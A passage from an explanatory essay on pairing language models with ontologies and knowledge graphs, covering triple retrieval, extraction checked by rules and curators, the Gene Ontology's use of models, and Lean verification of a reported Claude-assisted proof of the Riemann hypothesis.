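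Explicit statements are also easy to correct one at a time. In July 2026, SNOMED International retired 19 concepts from a branch called "Pathogeneses" but kept "Reactive" and "Immune" under another parent. By comparison, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents to change one belief in a language model. But a small change to an ontology can create a lot of work for its users. When the Gene Ontology retired "methylated histone binding" and related terms, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand, because no rule could determine which new term fitted each gene.

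Besides the labour of building them, the main drawback of hand-built ontologies is brittleness. A brittle system works well on the cases its builders foresaw and fails abruptly just outside them. Lenat liked the example of a medical program that diagnoses a rusty car with measles because the user has reported reddish spots. The program has no rule that only living things catch diseases. Cyc was supposed to fix this by supplying the missing common sense, but there is always another exception or background fact to add. Narrow ontologies avoid most of the problem because their users rarely ask about anything else.

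Lenat and Marcus call language models brittle too. In 2023, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies. The model failed to draw an obvious consequence from a fact it had, whereas the measles program reasoned correctly from too few facts. These weaknesses differ enough that combining the two kinds of system makes sense.

### Retrieving triples before answering

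A language model can use a knowledge graph without having memorised it. Suppose somebody asks what year the director of *Jaws* was born. The model translates the question into a formal query with two patterns, (*Jaws*, director, ?x) and (?x, year of birth, ?y). The database finds Steven Spielberg for ?x and 1946 for ?y, a program adds both triples to the prompt, and the model writes the answer. In a simpler version, the program fetches triples about *Jaws* and its neighbours in the graph, and the model combines them to answer the question.

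Detkov and colleagues found that models combine facts from the prompt more reliably than facts from memory, so retrieval should help. But they put the right facts in the prompt themselves, whereas a retrieval system has to find them first. Even with the facts in the prompt, the models were less accurate on longer chains, so letting the database combine the triples is safer for such questions.

The database can only answer the query it receives, so the translation must be accurate. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked almost right at first, but it had the date touching the object, omitted "you", and gave several relations the wrong names or the wrong number of arguments. GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. But even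 a rare mistake is dangerous when the query is well-formed but has the wrong meaning, because the database then returns an exact answer to a different question. Wrong relation names do less harm, since the database can reject them.

Retrieval also fails when the graph lacks the fact. Aleksander and colleagues report that only about 49% of protein-coding genes in a typical bacterium have a reviewed annotation that curators inferred from related genes. If a search for one of the other genes finds nothing, the model should treat the function as possibly missing from the graph. It may instead answer that the gene has no such function, or guess from its weights. A well-designed system would show the user which parts of an answer came from the graph.

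### Extracting triples for people or rules to check

Networks can also help to build the graph. A language model could propose the triple (Tom, married to, Vera) from the sentence "Tom and Vera married in May". A program then checks whether the names and the relation exist in the ontology and whether the triple contradicts an axiom. If the triple passes, a curator decides whether to accept it.

Such rules catch only some errors. If the model extracts (Vera, parent of, Vera) from a text by mistake, an axiom that nobody is their own parent is enough to reject it. But a wrong triple such as (Tom, parent of, Vera) has the right form and may violate no axiom, so somebody has to compare it with the text.

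The Gene Ontology's experience shows how hard that comparison can be. The consortium helped evaluate language models that wrote new terms and their definitions. The results showed some promise, but Aleksander and colleagues report that some plausible definitions were subtly wrong and that only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium has since deployed an agent, a language model that plans a task and calls other programs, to research and create terms. The agent checks its changes to the ontology with a validator called ROBOT. Curators were still evaluating this system in late 2025, so it isn't yet known how many subtle errors remain.

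Networks that predict a gene's function from its sequence have not met the consortium's standard either. The latest round of CAFA, a competition for such predictions, drew a record number of teams, many of them using deep networks, but the consortium judged the predictions too imprecise to include. It does accept annotations from other automatic methods if each is labeled with its type of evidence. Of about 108,000 annotations for RNA molecules that don't code for proteins, some 90,000 are computational inferences that no curator has reviewed individually. The labels let users who want only experimental results filter these out, which they could not do if the facts were mixed together in a network's weights.

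Extraction therefore moves the bottleneck from writing assertions to checking them, which can still save a lot of labour. If a curator needed one minute to check each proposed triple, a million triples would take about eight person-years. Writing a million assertions at Cyc's average rate took about 67. Errors that only an expert can spot may take much longer than a minute to check, which would reduce the saving.

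Some developers use the ontology as a checker during training instead. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's rBio, a language model for biology, received rewards during reinforcement learning when its answers agreed with the Gene Ontology. Aleksander and colleagues call an ontology used this way a "soft verifier". It nudges the model towards established facts during training, but nothing checks the finished model's answers against the ontology.

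### Proposing proofs for a checker to verify

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In the proof language Lean, every theorem and every step of its proof is a formal expression, and a program verifies that each step follows. The family's ninth triple makes a small example. Let h be a proof that every mother is a parent, and m a proof that Ruth is a mother. Then

h Ruth m

is a proof that Ruth is a parent. If somebody writes "h Tom m" instead, Lean rejects it, because m is about Ruth. It makes no difference whether a person or a network wrote the line, or how many failed attempts came before it.

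In November 2026, this method produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said Claude far outpaced him near the end, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

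The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks and also confirmed the proof of a more general hypothesis.

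A network can therefore help to produce a very large formal structure in which every step is correct. This is strong evidence that approximate calculations with vectors can yield exact knowledge. One wrong symbol in 17 million lines could have invalidated the proof, and a system that only reproduced similar cases would have had no proof of this theorem to copy.

The proof is not evidence that Claude's weights contain an ontology of mathematics, because Lean checked only the text Claude produced. Claude might represent definitions and theorems internally in an orderly way, or it might rely on many loosely connected habits and discard whatever Lean rejects, and either could produce the same file. The finished proof is also stored outside the network, where anyone can inspect it, correct a line and run the check again. Claude may not be able to reproduce it from memory.

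The same division of labour could help with ontologies whose logic makes reasoning slow. Finding a derivation may take a very long search, but checking one takes time roughly proportional to its length. Cyc's general theorem prover failed at the search. A network could suggest the steps and a small program could check them, so a bad suggestion would waste time but not produce a false conclusion.

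A checker of this kind can confirm that Ruth is a parent if she is a mother, but it cannot confirm the premise that she is a mother. This limit matters less in mathematics, where nearly everything of interest follows from a few agreed axioms. Most of the Gene Ontology's content comes from laboratory experiments, so when a network proposes a new function for a gene, a curator still has to read the paper or a biologist has to do the experiment.
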